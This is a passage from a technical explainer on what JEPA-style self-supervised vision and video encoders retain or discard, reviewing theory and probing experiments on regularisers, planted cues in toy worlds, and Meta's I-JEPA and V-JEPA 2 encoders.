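Levy and colleagues tested the idea on collages of CIFAR-10 photographs. In the traffic-light experiment, each collage has two photographs, each 32 pixels wide, above a 4-by-4-pixel light on a black canvas. The encoder compresses the whole collage into three numbers, few enough that features have to compete. The loss weights SIGReg at 0.1 and the prediction error at 0.9. A probe then predicts the light's state from the frozen latent, where chance accuracy is 50%. The probe's accuracy, averaged over three training runs per setting, increased with $q$, although the light's own future stayed equally random. Stronger regularisation weakened the effect.

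A second experiment used four photographs in two pairs, A/B and C/D. Within each pair, a photograph could be copied to its partner's position in the next frame. The researchers raised the probability that C is copied to D from 0.6 to 1 and changed nothing else. In all three runs and at all three regularisation strengths they tried, the latent switched from representing A/B better to representing C/D better. The switch happened because C/D had become more predictable. A and B were no harder to predict than before, and neither pair helped predict the other.

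A predictive set can also be too large for the latent. When the researchers enlarged the competing group from 2 photographs to 16, keeping the average copying probability the same, its photographs became harder to decode at every step. At 16, the small A/B pair was represented better than the larger group in all three runs, but in only one of three with weaker regularisation.

Two further experiments tested ways to steer what the encoder keeps. One added a loss for reconstructing a coarse version of C from the latent. At the largest weight, a probe could decode D almost as accurately as C, although the loss had no term for D. This result comes from one training run per setting in the main experiment. It suggests that a designer who wants the kettle's light in the latent could add a loss for something closely tied to it, such as the sound of boiling water if the videos have sound.

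The other experiment supplied C directly to the predictor as a separate input. D was then better represented when C was copied to it at least 75% of the time, as the theory predicts. But A was also better represented and B worse, which the theory doesn't explain because it only gives a value for A and B together.

### What the kettle's light would have to predict

The latent keeps the light in this way only if the light helps predict something else the latent records, such as steam, beyond what the rest of the latent already predicts. The light adds almost nothing to predicting steam one frame ahead, because the steam visible now already predicts it almost perfectly. The light is far more useful over a minute, because it distinguishes a kettle that is about to steam from a cold one. It might also help predict when somebody reaches for the handle, if people in the training videos tend to pour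 soon after the light goes out.

In V-JEPA 2, a mask can hide the spout for the whole clip and leave the light visible. The light is then one of the few clues to whether the hidden region contains steam. How much it helps prediction depends on how often the training videos show such a kettle, and on whether the target latents encode steam at all.

The proof does not cover V-JEPA 2, which lacks the explicit regulariser that the proof requires. The regulariser fixes the distribution of the latents; without it, an encoder could reduce its prediction error by making them less varied. The proof also assumes that the latent is too small to hold every feature and that training finds the best encoder. Without the assumption of bell-shaped errors, training maximises only a lower bound on the mutual information. Unlike V-JEPA 2, the collage models had no stop-gradient or moving average, so the prediction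 error adjusted their encoder through the target as well as the context.

Part of the mechanism should still carry over. In V-JEPA 2, the prediction error adjusts the main encoder, so if a visible light helps predict hidden steam, training can push the encoder to record the light more strongly. The moving average then carries the change to the target encoder. This is the fading argument in reverse, and it makes retention plausible but doesn't establish how useful the light would have to be.

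The theory also suggests that a JEPA whose predictor receives the agent's actions will favour features that those actions affect. Levy and colleagues did not test this with real actions, and it cannot apply to V-JEPA 2-AC, because its encoder is frozen.

### An additional input for what the context lacks

LeCun's original design offers a more direct solution with an additional input, which the lecture notes by Dawid and LeCun call $z$. If the predictor receives the light's state separately through this input, the light doesn't need to help predict anything. During training, the model searches for the value of $z$ that gives the smallest prediction error.

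In the two-bit patch of the previous section, the unpredictable light $C$ added $\beta^2$ to the squared error. If $z$ can be +1 or −1, the predictor can output $\alpha A+\beta z$, which equals the target $\alpha A+\beta C$ when $z=C$. The error is then zero for any $\beta$, so dropping the light from the encoder's output would not reduce it.

If $z$ could carry unlimited information, it could contain the whole target, and the predictor would not need the context. Dawid and LeCun therefore require a limit on that information, which a designer can impose by making $z$ discrete, low-dimensional, sparse or noisy.

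In V-JEPA, Bardes and colleagues use $z$ only to specify the positions of the hidden patches, as in I-JEPA, and these positions don't indicate whether a light is on.

Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, come closer to the original plan. Their model, S-JEPA, adds a random $z$ of 128 numbers to I-JEPA. During training, one small network proposes a distribution for $z$ after seeing the latents of both context and target, and another proposes one from the context alone. The loss is

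$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert s_y-g(s_x,z)\rVert^2+\kappa\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid s_x,s_y)\,\Vert\,p(z\mid s_x)\big),$$

where $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the latents of context and target, $g$ is the predictor, and $q$ and $p$ are the two distributions. The second term measures how much $z$ reveals beyond what the context suggests, and $\kappa$ sets the price of that information. After training, the model draws $z$ from $p$.

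This price determines which details benefit. Suppose that a detail the context cannot predict has a bell-shaped distribution and contributes variance $v$ to the target latent. If $z$ carries $R$ units of information about it (in nats, each about 1.44 bits), the loss from this detail is

$$v e^{-2R}+\kappa R.$$

With $\kappa=0.1$ and $v=1$, the best choice of $R$ reduces the loss from 1 to 0.20. With $v=0.04$, the best choice is $R=0$ and the loss stays at 0.04, because any information would add more to the loss than it removes. The threshold is $v=\kappa/2$. The kettle's light would not have to help predict anything to be kept, but the latent would already have to record it strongly enough to put $v$ above this threshold. Details below the threshold are under the same pressure as in I-JEPA.

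S-JEPA's $z$ appears to represent real ambiguity. When Giakoumoglou and colleagues turned predictions for different values of $z$ into pictures, these varied about four times as much in ambiguous regions as in regions such as sky or grass. It is less certain whether the encoder keeps more detail. With the larger of the two encoders tested, a linear probe counted objects in computer-generated scenes correctly 89.4% of the time, compared with 85.6% for I-JEPA. The researchers suggest that the encoder retains geometric structure that a single prediction would suppress. But accuracy at distinguishing species in photographs, which often depends on small markings, fell from 48.4% to 44.3%. The main comparisons rest on one training run each, and none tests a detail known to be unpredictable from the visible patches.

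S-JEPA still uses a slowly updated target encoder, and its penalty on $z$ doesn't constrain the encoder's latents. It also has only one $z$ per image, which would have to encode the light along with the crumbs, the steam and everything else that the context leaves open. A planner built on such a model would need some care in how it handles $z$. If it could choose $z$ along with the actions, it could match a goal photograph with the light on by picking a $z$ for which the model predicts that the light comes on.

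### Regularisers that make the latent use all its dimensions

A different reason a regulariser such as SIGReg can preserve an unpredictable feature is that something must fill the latent's dimensions. LeJEPA is a simplified JEPA with no predictor. It learns similar latents for two related views, such as successive frames, and uses SIGReg to prevent collapse. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that, under certain conditions, this method recovers all the variables that describe the world.

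Let $w$ be a list of $N$ such variables, for example the positions of objects and the brightness of a lamp. They are independent of one another, each has a bell-shaped distribution with variance 1, and from one view to the next they change according to

$$w'=\rho w+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is fresh noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the views. The camera may turn $w$ into an image in a complicated way. Let $h(w)$ be the latent that the encoder finally produces, also with $N$ numbers, and suppose that SIGReg has succeeded completely, so that $h(w)$ has the required bell-shaped distribution. The theorem states that

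$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(w')-h(w)\rVert^2\ge 2(1-\rho)N,$$

with equality only if $h(w)=Qw$ for some rotation or reflection $Q$.

An encoder with exactly $N$ dimensions to fill does best by copying all $N$ variables, even if $\rho$ is low and each is hard to predict, because curved functions of a variable are less stable than the variable itself. A linear function of $w$ has a correlation of $\rho$ between the two views, a quadratic one $\rho^2$ and a cubic one $\rho^3$. At $\rho=0.9$, a dimension that copies a variable adds 0.20 to the loss, while one that records a purely quadratic function adds 0.38. In simulations that met the conditions, a linear readout recovered over 99.9% of the variables' variance with up to 2,048 dimensions.

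A rotation mixes the variables, so LeJEPA's embedding may not have a single number that represents the light. *DSReg* (2026) treats this as a weakness and aims to recover each variable separately. The mixing doesn't make a goal harder to reach, because a rotation leaves distances unchanged. If the conditions held in the kitchen, a difference in the light would affect the goal distance as much as an equally large difference in the mug's position, with each measured relative to its usual variation.

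However, these conditions exclude most of what makes the light interesting. A light that is either on or off does not have a bell-shaped distribution, and a second theorem shows that, among worlds of this general type, the guarantee holds only for bell-shaped variables. The variables must also be independent, so the light cannot help predict steam. If a new coin flip sets the light in each view, then $\rho=0$, which the theorem does not allow.

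More importantly, all variables share the same $\rho$. Suppose the mug's position has a correlation of 0.99 between views and the light one of 0.5. The theorem's proof uses only the requirement that the latent's dimensions be uncorrelated and have equal variance. Under that requirement alone, filling a dimension with a quadratic function of the mug's position, which has a correlation of 0.98, gives a lower prediction error than filling it with the light. The same is true up to the 68th power, since $0.99^{68}$ is just above 0.5. The full requirement that the latent's distribution be bell-shaped rules out these functions, but H-JEPA's proof about static backgrounds shows that highly predictable content can satisfy it too.

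Klindt and colleagues found that the guarantee weakened outside its conditions. They trained encoders on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When the joint angles followed the theorem's random process, a linear readout recovered 95% of their variance at $\rho=0.99$ and 67% at $\rho=0.3$. When the angles came from the movements of a trained controller and the two views were one frame apart, the readout recovered 71% of the variance for the steadier joint and none for the other. At 16 frames apart, it recovered 87% for the less steady joint and 63% for the steadier one, so unequal predictability cannot be the whole explanation. The recorded movements also broke several of the theorem's other assumptions.

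The number of latent dimensions also affects what the encoder keeps. When the world had eight variables and the latent had fewer dimensions, the encoder recovered about as many variables as the latent had dimensions and recovered the rest poorly. Which variables it keeps is an open question. If the latent has more dimensions than the world has variables, the extra ones must collapse or hold redundant information, as Klindt and colleagues note in the first version of the paper. SIGReg opposes collapse because it pushes the latent to fill every dimension even if the data have a simpler structure, as *UR-JEPA* (2026) points out.

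This pressure can lead an encoder to keep noise. In *Good Views Are Not Enough*, Xu (2026) constructs a world with two scenes, each of which can look two ways, with the look drawn independently for each view. An encoder that records only the scene produces two distinct values, which match a bell-shaped distribution poorly. Recording the look as well gives four values and a better match. The total loss is then below 0.369, while every encoder that ignores the look has a loss above 0.417. The best encoder must therefore keep a feature that cannot be predicted from the other view. Xu reaches the same conclusion in a second example with 512 dimensions, but proves only that noise must make up at least 0.015% of the latent's variance.

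Xu also trained small encoders on a similar four-state world in which a label depended more on the unpredictable feature than on the scene. When the regulariser only fixed the latent's variance, a small nonlinear probe predicted the label 0.229 nats worse than it did from an encoder trained on the label itself. With a SIGReg-style regulariser, the encoder kept the unpredictable feature in a form the probe could use, and the gap was 0.029 nats, too small to distinguish from zero.

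It is doubtful how strongly this works in large encoders, because SIGReg does not fully achieve its aim. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) find that LeJEPA's trained latents do not spread equally in every direction, and argue that requiring similar latents conflicts with the bell-shaped target.

If a regulariser of this kind did preserve the kettle's light, it would do so only because the light made the latents more varied. The light would not have to help predict anything, but it would compete with every other source of variation. The wood grain is easier to predict from frame to frame and differs from kitchen to kitchen, and the crumbs and steam vary far more than a single light that is either on or off.

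## Experiments that plant a known feature in a small world

Researchers who generate their own images decide what each one contains, how it changes and which parts matter for the task, whereas nobody can list every feature that an encoder might record from a photograph of a real kitchen. Several groups have trained JEPAs on such artificial worlds and then used probes to find out which features remained in the latents. The encoders failed either by dropping a cue that determines the right action or by filling the latent with static background irrelevant to the task.

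### Noise that changes and noise that stays

One of the simplest worlds is a single bright dot on a square of 28 by 28 pixels. In *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, Sobal, LeCun and colleagues (2022) generated a million sequences of 17 frames in which an action moves the dot a short, known distance at each step. They added background noise, using either random pixels or photographs from CIFAR-10. The background changed every frame in one condition, and in the other it stayed the same within each sequence but differed between sequences.

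The encoder turns the first frame into a latent of 512 numbers. The predictor computes the latents of the 16 later frames from that latent and the actions, and a linear probe estimates the dot's position from each. The researchers trained two JEPAs with different safeguards against collapse. One used VICReg, a regulariser that keeps every number in the latent varying and penalises duplication among them. The other used SimCLR, a loss that is low when a predicted latent resembles the true one more than it resembles latents from other sequences.

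When the background changed in every frame, the probe located the dot well with both JEPAs. The JEPAs needed no retuning as the noise grew brighter, whereas a reconstruction network did much worse without it. When the background was fixed, both JEPAs failed, even though the researchers tried 100 random combinations of settings for each type and level of noise. The reconstruction network still worked with fixed noise up to one and a half times as bright as the dot.

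The first condition supports LeCun's case for JEPAs, since unpredictable noise did not stop the model from capturing the dot. Sobal and colleagues explain the failure in the second condition by arguing that copying a static background adds nothing to the prediction error, a simpler form of H-JEPA's later argument.

*VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) appears to offer stronger support for LeCun. (VJEPA is a variational JEPA, which predicts a probability distribution over latents, and is not Meta's V-JEPA.) The test is named after the "noisy TV" problem, a thought experiment in which a curious agent gets stuck watching television static because the static never becomes predictable. Each observation is a list of 20 numbers that mixes four signal variables with four distractor variables, and the latent holds only four numbers. Huang multiplied the distractor by a factor between 0 and 8. At 8, a linear probe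 recovered 93% of the signal's variance from an ordinary JEPA and 87% from the variational one, compared with 50% from an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input, and 58% from a network that predicts the next observation.

However, this distractor is not much like television static. It follows the rule

$$d_{t+1}=0.9\,d_t+v_t,$$

where $v_t$ is fresh noise, so its current value accounts for 81% of the variance of its next value, however large the multiplier. Huang calls it predictable when describing the set-up, although a later passage speaks of discarding "unpredictable distractors". The signal is over 99% predictable from one step to the next. The JEPA therefore favoured a very predictable set of variables over a fairly predictable one, and even so the probe recovered 18% of the distractor's variance from it. The distractor also drowns out the signal less than the description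 suggests. Huang puts its variance at up to about 64 times the signal's, but the reported signal-to-noise ratio of −2.2 decibels corresponds to about 1.7 times.

The autoencoder also did poorly because it had to compress eight variables into four numbers. Under that limit, a network that has to reconstruct everything does best by keeping the variables with the most variance. Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko (2026) ran a similar linear test, in which a JEPA at first seemed far more robust to noise than autoencoders. They traced much of the autoencoders' failure to this bottleneck and to differences between the training objectives. Huang's figures also come from a single random seed, and Huang notes that with other seeds the ordinary JEPA sometimes collapsed at intermediate noise levels.

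### Static detail that crowds out moving objects

A fixed background of random pixels might be an unusually hard distractor because it covers the whole image, so Sobal and colleagues also tried a world with three dots, each in its own colour channel. The actions move one dot, another moves at random, and the third stays still within a sequence but changes position between sequences. The errors below are distances on a square with sides of length 1.

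| Method | Error for the controlled dot | Error for the stationary dot |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.289 |
| Untrained network | 0.235 | 0.265 |
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.066 |
| JEPA with SimCLR | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Predicting the action from two latents | 0.035 | 0.272 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.026 |

The controlled dot's position can be predicted from where it starts and the actions that follow, and reconstruction preserved both dots. Yet the probe located the controlled dot less accurately with the VICReg version than with an untrained network.

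SimCLR's error of 0.193 for the controlled dot is harder to interpret. For the random dot, even a network trained directly on the true positions had a similar error, 0.180, because the first frame does not reveal where that dot will go. SimCLR's latent may therefore have contained the controlled dot's approximate starting position, while the predictor failed to update it according to the actions. Probing only the predictor's output cannot show whether the encoder dropped a feature or the predictor failed to update it.

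In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) also probed the encoder directly. They built simple versions of three computer games and trained LeWorldModel on them. LeWorldModel is a small JEPA that predicts the next frame's latent from recent latents and actions, and uses SIGReg to prevent collapse. Its latent has 192 numbers, and six to eight numbers describe everything in a game except velocities, so the latent had enough room for them. The probes were fairly large nonlinear networks, which can find information even if the latent stores it in an awkward form. An error of 0 means the probe read a feature perfectly, and an error of 1 means it did no better than guessing the average.

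In Pong, a game in which two bats hit a ball back and forth, LeWorldModel's latent retained information about the score, with an error of 0.003, but lost it for the ball (0.999) and the bats (1.002). According to the caption of the paper's opening figure, the latent also retained information about the bats, but the measured error contradicts this. An untrained encoder gave errors of 0.143 for the ball and 0.093 for the bats, so training removed information that was there at the start.

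The results for a golf game resemble the kitchen counter case even more closely. The player steers a ball towards a hole past moving obstacles, on a wood-grain background. LeWorldModel kept the wood grain, with a probe error of 0.084, but lost nearly everything else, with errors of 0.942 for the ball and about 1.00 for both kinds of obstacle. In a game about a jumping dinosaur, the probe's error for the dinosaur fell to about 0.1 after 5,000 training steps but was back at 1 by step 20,000, with no sign of this rise in the training loss.

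The games follow fixed rules, so a model given the recent frames and the actions has enough information to predict the ball. As with the controlled dot, the ball disappears more because it is hard to learn to predict than because it is impossible to predict. A scoreboard that hardly changes is easy to predict even before the predictor has learned anything about bouncing.

Poor settings account for quite a lot of this in Pong, where the error after a search over settings was 0.163 for the ball and 0.018 for the bats. In the golf game, a similar search left the ball at 0.909 and the obstacles at 1.00. Karmann and colleagues also tried a version with a stop-gradient on the target, a feature of V-JEPA 2's training that LeWorldModel lacks. At default settings, this version kept much of the ball in Pong (0.174) but lost both the dinosaur and the cactus in its path (1.002 each). They regard the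 preference for slow features as well documented, and cite Sobal and colleagues and a 2026 post by the Enigma team, *The obsessed encoder*. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (Zhu, Penachio and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure, "physical representation laziness", in models like LeWorldModel. It occurs mostly in highly dynamic environments, and can occur even when SIGReg prevents collapse.

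Training the model to predict the action from two consecutive latents, the remedy that H-JEPA adopted, replaces one gap with another. In Pong it preserved the bats almost perfectly (0.002) and lost both the ball and the score. Karmann and colleagues proposed a different addition, which needs no actions. A second encoder $D$ processes the difference between two successive images $o_t$ and $o_{t+1}$, and a small network $G$ has to predict the result from the two images' latents. The extra loss is

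$$\lVert D(o_{t+1}-o_t)-G(z_t,z_{t+1})\rVert^2.$$

SIGReg stops $D$ from giving every difference the same code, so $G$ can succeed only if the latents record what changed. With this loss, every feature in all three games had an error below 0.1. In another experiment, four simulated control tasks had a wood texture in the background, with a different piece of the texture in each episode. With 25-step plans, LeWorldModel succeeded in 20.4% of attempts on average and MotionJEPA in 81.8%. Adding action prediction raised MotionJEPA's average to 86.4%.

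For a kettle, the difference between two images contains the light only when it switches on or off, but contains the steam in almost every frame. A loss of this kind therefore counteracts the preference for static detail, but it doesn't distinguish which changes matter.

### A cue that determines the right action

In the moving-dot and game worlds, the JEPAs lost features they could in principle have predicted. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) examines a feature that is both unpredictable and important. The experiment crosses two properties, controllability and relevance. A feature is controllable if the agent's actions change it and exogenous if they don't. It is relevant, in this experiment's narrower sense, if it determines which action earns a reward.

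The main world consists of grey 12-by-12-pixel images. A 3-by-3-pixel patch in one corner is in one of two states, and a pattern of four gratings moves behind it by a fixed rule. In the critical condition, a coin flip sets the patch's state in every frame, whatever the agent does. The agent earns a reward of 1 if its action matches the patch's current state and 0 otherwise. The agent therefore has to see the patch to act well, but no model can predict the patch's next state from earlier frames.

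Pendharkar trained the same encoder with several objectives, each three times, on 20,000 frame-to-frame transitions. The JEPAs combine a slowly updated target encoder, as in V-JEPA, with a VICReg-style regulariser. Pendharkar then tested whether a linear probe could read the patch from the frozen latent. The table gives the probe's accuracy, where chance is 50%.

| Objective | Controllable, relevant | Controllable, irrelevant | Exogenous, irrelevant | Exogenous, relevant |
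|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| JEPA | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| JEPA with actions as input to the predictor | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| JEPA rewarding controllability | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| JEPA with reward labels | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

The last column contains the main result. None of the JEPAs trained without rewards kept the cue that determines the right action, while the one trained with rewards kept it perfectly. A separate estimate of mutual information agreed with the probe, giving 0.00 nats about the cue in the reward-free latents and 0.69 nats, all the information in a coin flip, in the latents trained with rewards. The latents had not collapsed, since they still varied in the equivalent of about 40 directions. In a further check, based on one training run, Pendharkar measured the distance between the average latents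 for the two states of the patch, relative to the spread of the latents. It was 0.105 for the JEPA and about 2.0 for reconstruction.

In a second world, where a marker represents the agent on a drifting texture, the ordinary JEPA again scored 0.51. The JEPA with actions as input scored 0.61, but its scores varied widely between runs. For the JEPA that rewards controllability, the linear probe was near chance at 0.52, but the estimated mutual information was 0.11 nats, so some information about the cue may have remained in a form that a linear probe can't read.

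Pendharkar also varied the patch's predictability, while leaving its importance unchanged, by changing the probability $p$ that the patch keeps its state from one frame to the next. At $p=0.5$ the patch is random, with equal odds of staying or changing, and at $p=1$ it never changes. In a third world, with images of 32 by 32 pixels, the JEPA's probe accuracy was 0.61 at $p=0.5$ and 1.00 at $p=1$, while reconstruction stayed at 1.00. This is the best evidence that unpredictability caused the loss, because nothing else differed between the two conditions. The evidence is limited, though, because the paper gives results only for the two ends of the range, and the lower figure varied by 0.13 between runs. The same paper's capacity test, in the same world at the same nominal settings, also gives 0.52 rather than 0.61.

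The capacity test varied the length of the latent from 16 to 1,024 numbers. In the main world, the JEPA's accuracy rose only from 0.51 to 0.56. A latent of 1,024 numbers has seven times as many numbers as the image has pixels, so lack of space cannot explain why the cue is missing. The regulariser does not force the encoder to include the cue either, since a nonlinear encoder can fill the spare numbers with predictable nonlinear functions of the moving gratings. Levy and colleagues' theory also suggests that the cue would be left out, because it does not help to predict anything else in the image.

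### What the reward labels add

Pendharkar's remedy needs few reward labels. With rewards labelled for 1% of the transitions, the probe's accuracy was 0.72. At 2%, or 400 transitions, it was 0.77, just above the paper's threshold of 0.75 for counting a feature as retained, but the cue was still not reliably readable. At 5%, accuracy reached 1.00. The remedy is also impressively selective. The reward-trained JEPA kept the two relevant features and neither of the irrelevant ones, whereas reconstruction kept the cue only because it kept everything.

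Part of this efficiency comes from the design of the task. There are two actions, and the reward depends only on whether the action matches the cue, so anyone who knows the action and the reward can work out the cue. A reward label is therefore as informative as a label that names the cue. In a kitchen, a low score could mean that the kettle was off, that the mug was in the wrong place or that the robot had spilled the water, so singling out the light would presumably take many more labels.

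Actions can serve the same purpose as rewards. Pendharkar trained another JEPA to predict the action from two consecutive latents. It scored 0.52 on the exogenous cue when the actions were random and 1.00 when they came from an agent that usually chose correctly, because predicting that agent's actions requires knowing the cue. Pendharkar counts this as another form of supervision, but it suggests a practical source of information about what is relevant. Recordings of people who wait for the kettle's light to go out before they pour would link the light to an action, even without labels.

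Both remedies have to act while the encoder is still learning. Pendharkar suggests that a small reward-trained adapter on top of a frozen JEPA encoder might be enough. Such an adapter could make a faint trace of the light easier to read or give it more weight, but it can't recover the difference if the latent is the same whether the light is on or off. People also usually supply goal photographs long after training has finished, and the training rewards may not have covered what they want.

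### Why the controllable features disappeared as well

In the table, the ordinary JEPA and the one that takes actions as input also lost the controllable features, with an accuracy of 0.51, which complicates Pendharkar's account.

For the ordinary JEPA this is what one should expect. A controllable patch switches state depending on the action, the actions were random, and the predictor did not receive them. From its point of view the patch was as unpredictable as a coin flip. (The identical figures for relevant and irrelevant features in the reward-free rows are also to be expected, since relevance consists only in a reward that these models never receive.)

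The other JEPA did receive the actions, which together with the patch's current state determine its next state exactly. An ideal model could therefore have encoded the patch without adding any prediction error, and Levy and colleagues' theory suggests that such a model should favour features that actions affect. Pendharkar reports that this JEPA still lost the patch, but does not explain why. One possible reason is the switching rule. If one action flips the patch and the other leaves it unchanged, neither the current state nor the action alone helps predict the next state. Until the predictor learns to combine the two, the patch is as unpredictable as noise, and training may remove it from the latent before then. Sobal and colleagues' dot is easier to predict because its next position is close to its current one whatever the action, and their JEPAs kept it when nothing static competed with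 it.

The model in this row of the table did equally badly on a cue it could have predicted, so the row cannot show that the exogenous cue disappeared because it was exogenous or unpredictable. The results for the JEPA that rewards controllability are also inconclusive, because its 0.67 on controllable features is the average of one run that scored 1.00 and two that stayed near chance. Pendharkar's central claim therefore rests mainly on the ordinary JEPA and on the two ends of the predictability sweep.

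### From a coin flip to a kettle light

The lost cue and the retained wood grain both follow from a preference for whatever is easy to predict from the previous frame, although they seem to call for opposite corrections. Sobal and colleagues give the example of a JEPA trained on dashcam videos, which might focus on the easily predicted pattern of the clouds and neglect what other road users are doing.

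A kettle's light resembles the wood grain more than Pendharkar's coin flip. If a kettle takes three minutes to boil and a camera records ten frames a second, the light stays on for 1,800 consecutive frames, which puts Pendharkar's $p$ above 0.999. For a model that predicts the next frame, the light is nearly as predictable as Pong's scoreboard, and the upper end of the sweep suggests it could well survive. Many things that people care about in a room, such as whether a door is open or a stove is on, stay the same until somebody acts. A result about a cue that changes at random ten times a second does not carry over to them. It applies better to events such as a person walking into view, although people move smoothly once they are in the picture.

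The light's steadiness doesn't help V-JEPA 2's encoder, because the masks hide the same region in every frame of a clip. None of the experiments here hides part of an image and trains a model to predict the latent of the hidden part. A closer test would keep a cue constant within each clip, make it impossible to guess from its surroundings, and train with V-JEPA's masks.

Other differences make the small worlds harsher than V-JEPA 2's training in some ways and milder in others. They are harsher in that the small encoders summarise a whole image in a single list of numbers. V-JEPA 2 has one latent per block of video, so a light competes mainly with whatever else is in its block. Real videos also contain many more things that a light might help to predict. Pendharkar's experiment is milder in that its cue covers 9 of 144 pixels, or about 6% of the image. An indicator light in a photograph of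 a kitchen covers far less, and Littwin and colleagues' theory implies that small features fare worse.

None of the studies tested a large pretrained model. Sobal and colleagues used an encoder with three convolutional layers and say it is unclear whether their results hold for bigger models and more complicated videos. Pendharkar stresses that the findings do not show that V-JEPA, or any other particular pretrained model, fails at a real task, and suggests testing a pretrained V-JEPA 2-AC encoder next.

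## What the trained I-JEPA and V-JEPA encoders retain

Meta's released encoders are far larger than those in the small experiments, and they learned from photographs and videos whose contents nobody controlled. Researchers have examined these encoders by freezing them and trying to recover information from their latents, either with a probe or by turning the latents back into pictures.

### What a probe can show

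If a probe accurately predicts a feature from the latents of new photographs, the latents contain information about that feature, but they may not encode the feature itself. For example, a probe could predict whether a kettle's indicator light is on by using information about steam, even if the latents were identical with the light on and off. Testing whether the latents encode the light itself would require pairs of photographs that differ only in whether the light is on.

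A probe's failure is harder to interpret, because the latents may hold the information in a form that the probe cannot use. Bardes and colleagues compared two ways of combining the more than 1,500 latents that V-JEPA produces for each clip. When they averaged the latents, the classifier correctly labelled 56.7% of the clips in Kinetics-400, a collection of videos of everyday activities. When a small attention network learned how much weight to give each latent, accuracy rose to 73.7%. On Something-Something, a collection of clips of people handling objects, it rose from 50.1% to 66.2%. The encoder was the same in both cases, so the averaging probe had missed information that the latents contained.

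What a probe can recover also depends on which layers supply the latents. Assran and colleagues trained probes to recognise dives in competition clips from the Diving-48 dataset. Accuracy was 82.9% with latents from V-JEPA 2's last layer alone and 86.7% with three earlier layers added. V-JEPA 2-AC takes its goal latent from the last layer, so a probe that also reads earlier layers can overstate the information available to the planner.

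### Pictures decoded from latents

*Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* reports a test of I-JEPA that uses a decoder, a separate generative network that turns latents into pictures. The decoder starts from random noise, so it produces a different picture each time, even from the same latent. Whatever stays constant across these pictures reflects information in the latent, and the paper treats whatever varies as information the latent lacks.

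When the decoder worked from the predictor's output for a hidden region, the main object parts, such as the back of a bird or the top of a car, stayed constant and had the correct pose, while fine detail and the background varied. However, any predictor that cannot see the region would give a similar result. Such a predictor cannot output the state of a hidden light if the context gives no hint of it, even if the target latent records that state perfectly.

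The target encoder sees the whole image, so pictures decoded from its latents are better evidence of what the encoder drops. Objects and their poses again stayed constant, while low-level detail and the background varied. In the same kind of pictures for MSN, an invariance-based encoder that learns to ignore hand-chosen alterations, even the pose, size and number of objects varied. I-JEPA therefore retained considerably more of the scene's layout than MSN did.

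But the decoder received only the average of all the patch latents. The I-JEPA encoder in this test divides an image into 256 patches, so a patch showing the kettle's light would contribute 1/256 of the average. Information about the light could be missing from the average and still be present in that patch's latent.

Bardes and colleagues decoded V-JEPA's predictions for the hidden regions of videos. The objects in the decoded regions moved consistently with their surroundings, and some stayed the same after being partly covered. These pictures also come from predicted latents, so they are better evidence about the predictor than about the encoder.

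Assran and colleagues decoded V-JEPA 2's latents for frames of robot videos, without averaging them over the image. The decoded pictures showed the parts of the scene that matter for controlling the robot, but the background was blurry. They attribute the blur partly to the decoder's limited capacity. The decoder's training is another likely cause, because a network that outputs a single picture and minimises squared pixel error tends to blur details the latent doesn't determine. An indicator light covers so few pixels that drawing it wrongly would barely raise this error, so its absence from a decoded picture would be weak evidence that the latent had discarded it.

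### Predicting pixels or latents

The I-JEPA paper also compared two networks of the same size, one that predicted latents and one that predicted pixels. A linear probe on each network learned to recognise objects from 1% of the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories. Its accuracy was 66.9% with the latent-predicting network and 40.7% with the pixel-predicting one, even though the pixel-predicting network had trained for longer.

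In Bardes and colleagues' matched comparison, predicting latents had a clear advantage on Kinetics but almost none on Something-Something. Many Kinetics labels can be guessed from the objects in view, while Something-Something labels describe movements, such as pushing something from left to right, regardless of the object.

The advantage mostly disappears when researchers fine-tune the whole encoder on the task. After fine-tuning on Kinetics, the two V-JEPA variants reached 85.6% and 85.4%. On ImageNet, I-JEPA reached 87.1%, while MAE, the pixel-reconstruction method, reached 87.8% but took more than five times as many passes through the data. Much of the benefit of predicting latents therefore seems to be that the main content becomes easier to read. But fine-tuning also changes the encoder, so these figures cannot show that the encoders being compared contained the same information beforehand.

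Such accuracies tell us little about fine detail, because a label carries so little information. Naming one of a thousand categories takes at most $\log_2 1000\approx 10$ bits. For a frame of 256 by 256 pixels, V-JEPA 2's largest encoder outputs 256 latents of 1,408 numbers each, or about 360,000 numbers. A probe can recognise a kettle even if none of those numbers depends on its light.

### Motion, appearance and a package of tea

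V-JEPA 2's strongest results are on tests of motion. Assran and colleagues used the same kind of probe to compare it with other frozen encoders. InternVideo2 learned mainly from videos with text, DINOv2 from images alone, and SigLIP2 and Perception Encoder from images with captions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Encoder | Something-Something | Diving-48 | Kinetics-400 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
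| V-JEPA 2 | 75.3 | 90.1 | 86.6 | 84.6 |
| InternVideo2 | 69.7 | 86.4 | 89.4 | 85.8 |
| DINOv2 | 50.7 | 82.5 | 83.6 | 86.1 |
| SigLIP2 | 49.9 | 75.3 | 87.3 | 88.0 |
| Perception Encoder | 55.4 | 76.9 | 88.5 | 87.6 |

V-JEPA 2 clearly leads on the first two tests, which depend on movement, but is only competitive on the other two, which depend mostly on appearance. The encoders were trained on different data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of predicting latents.

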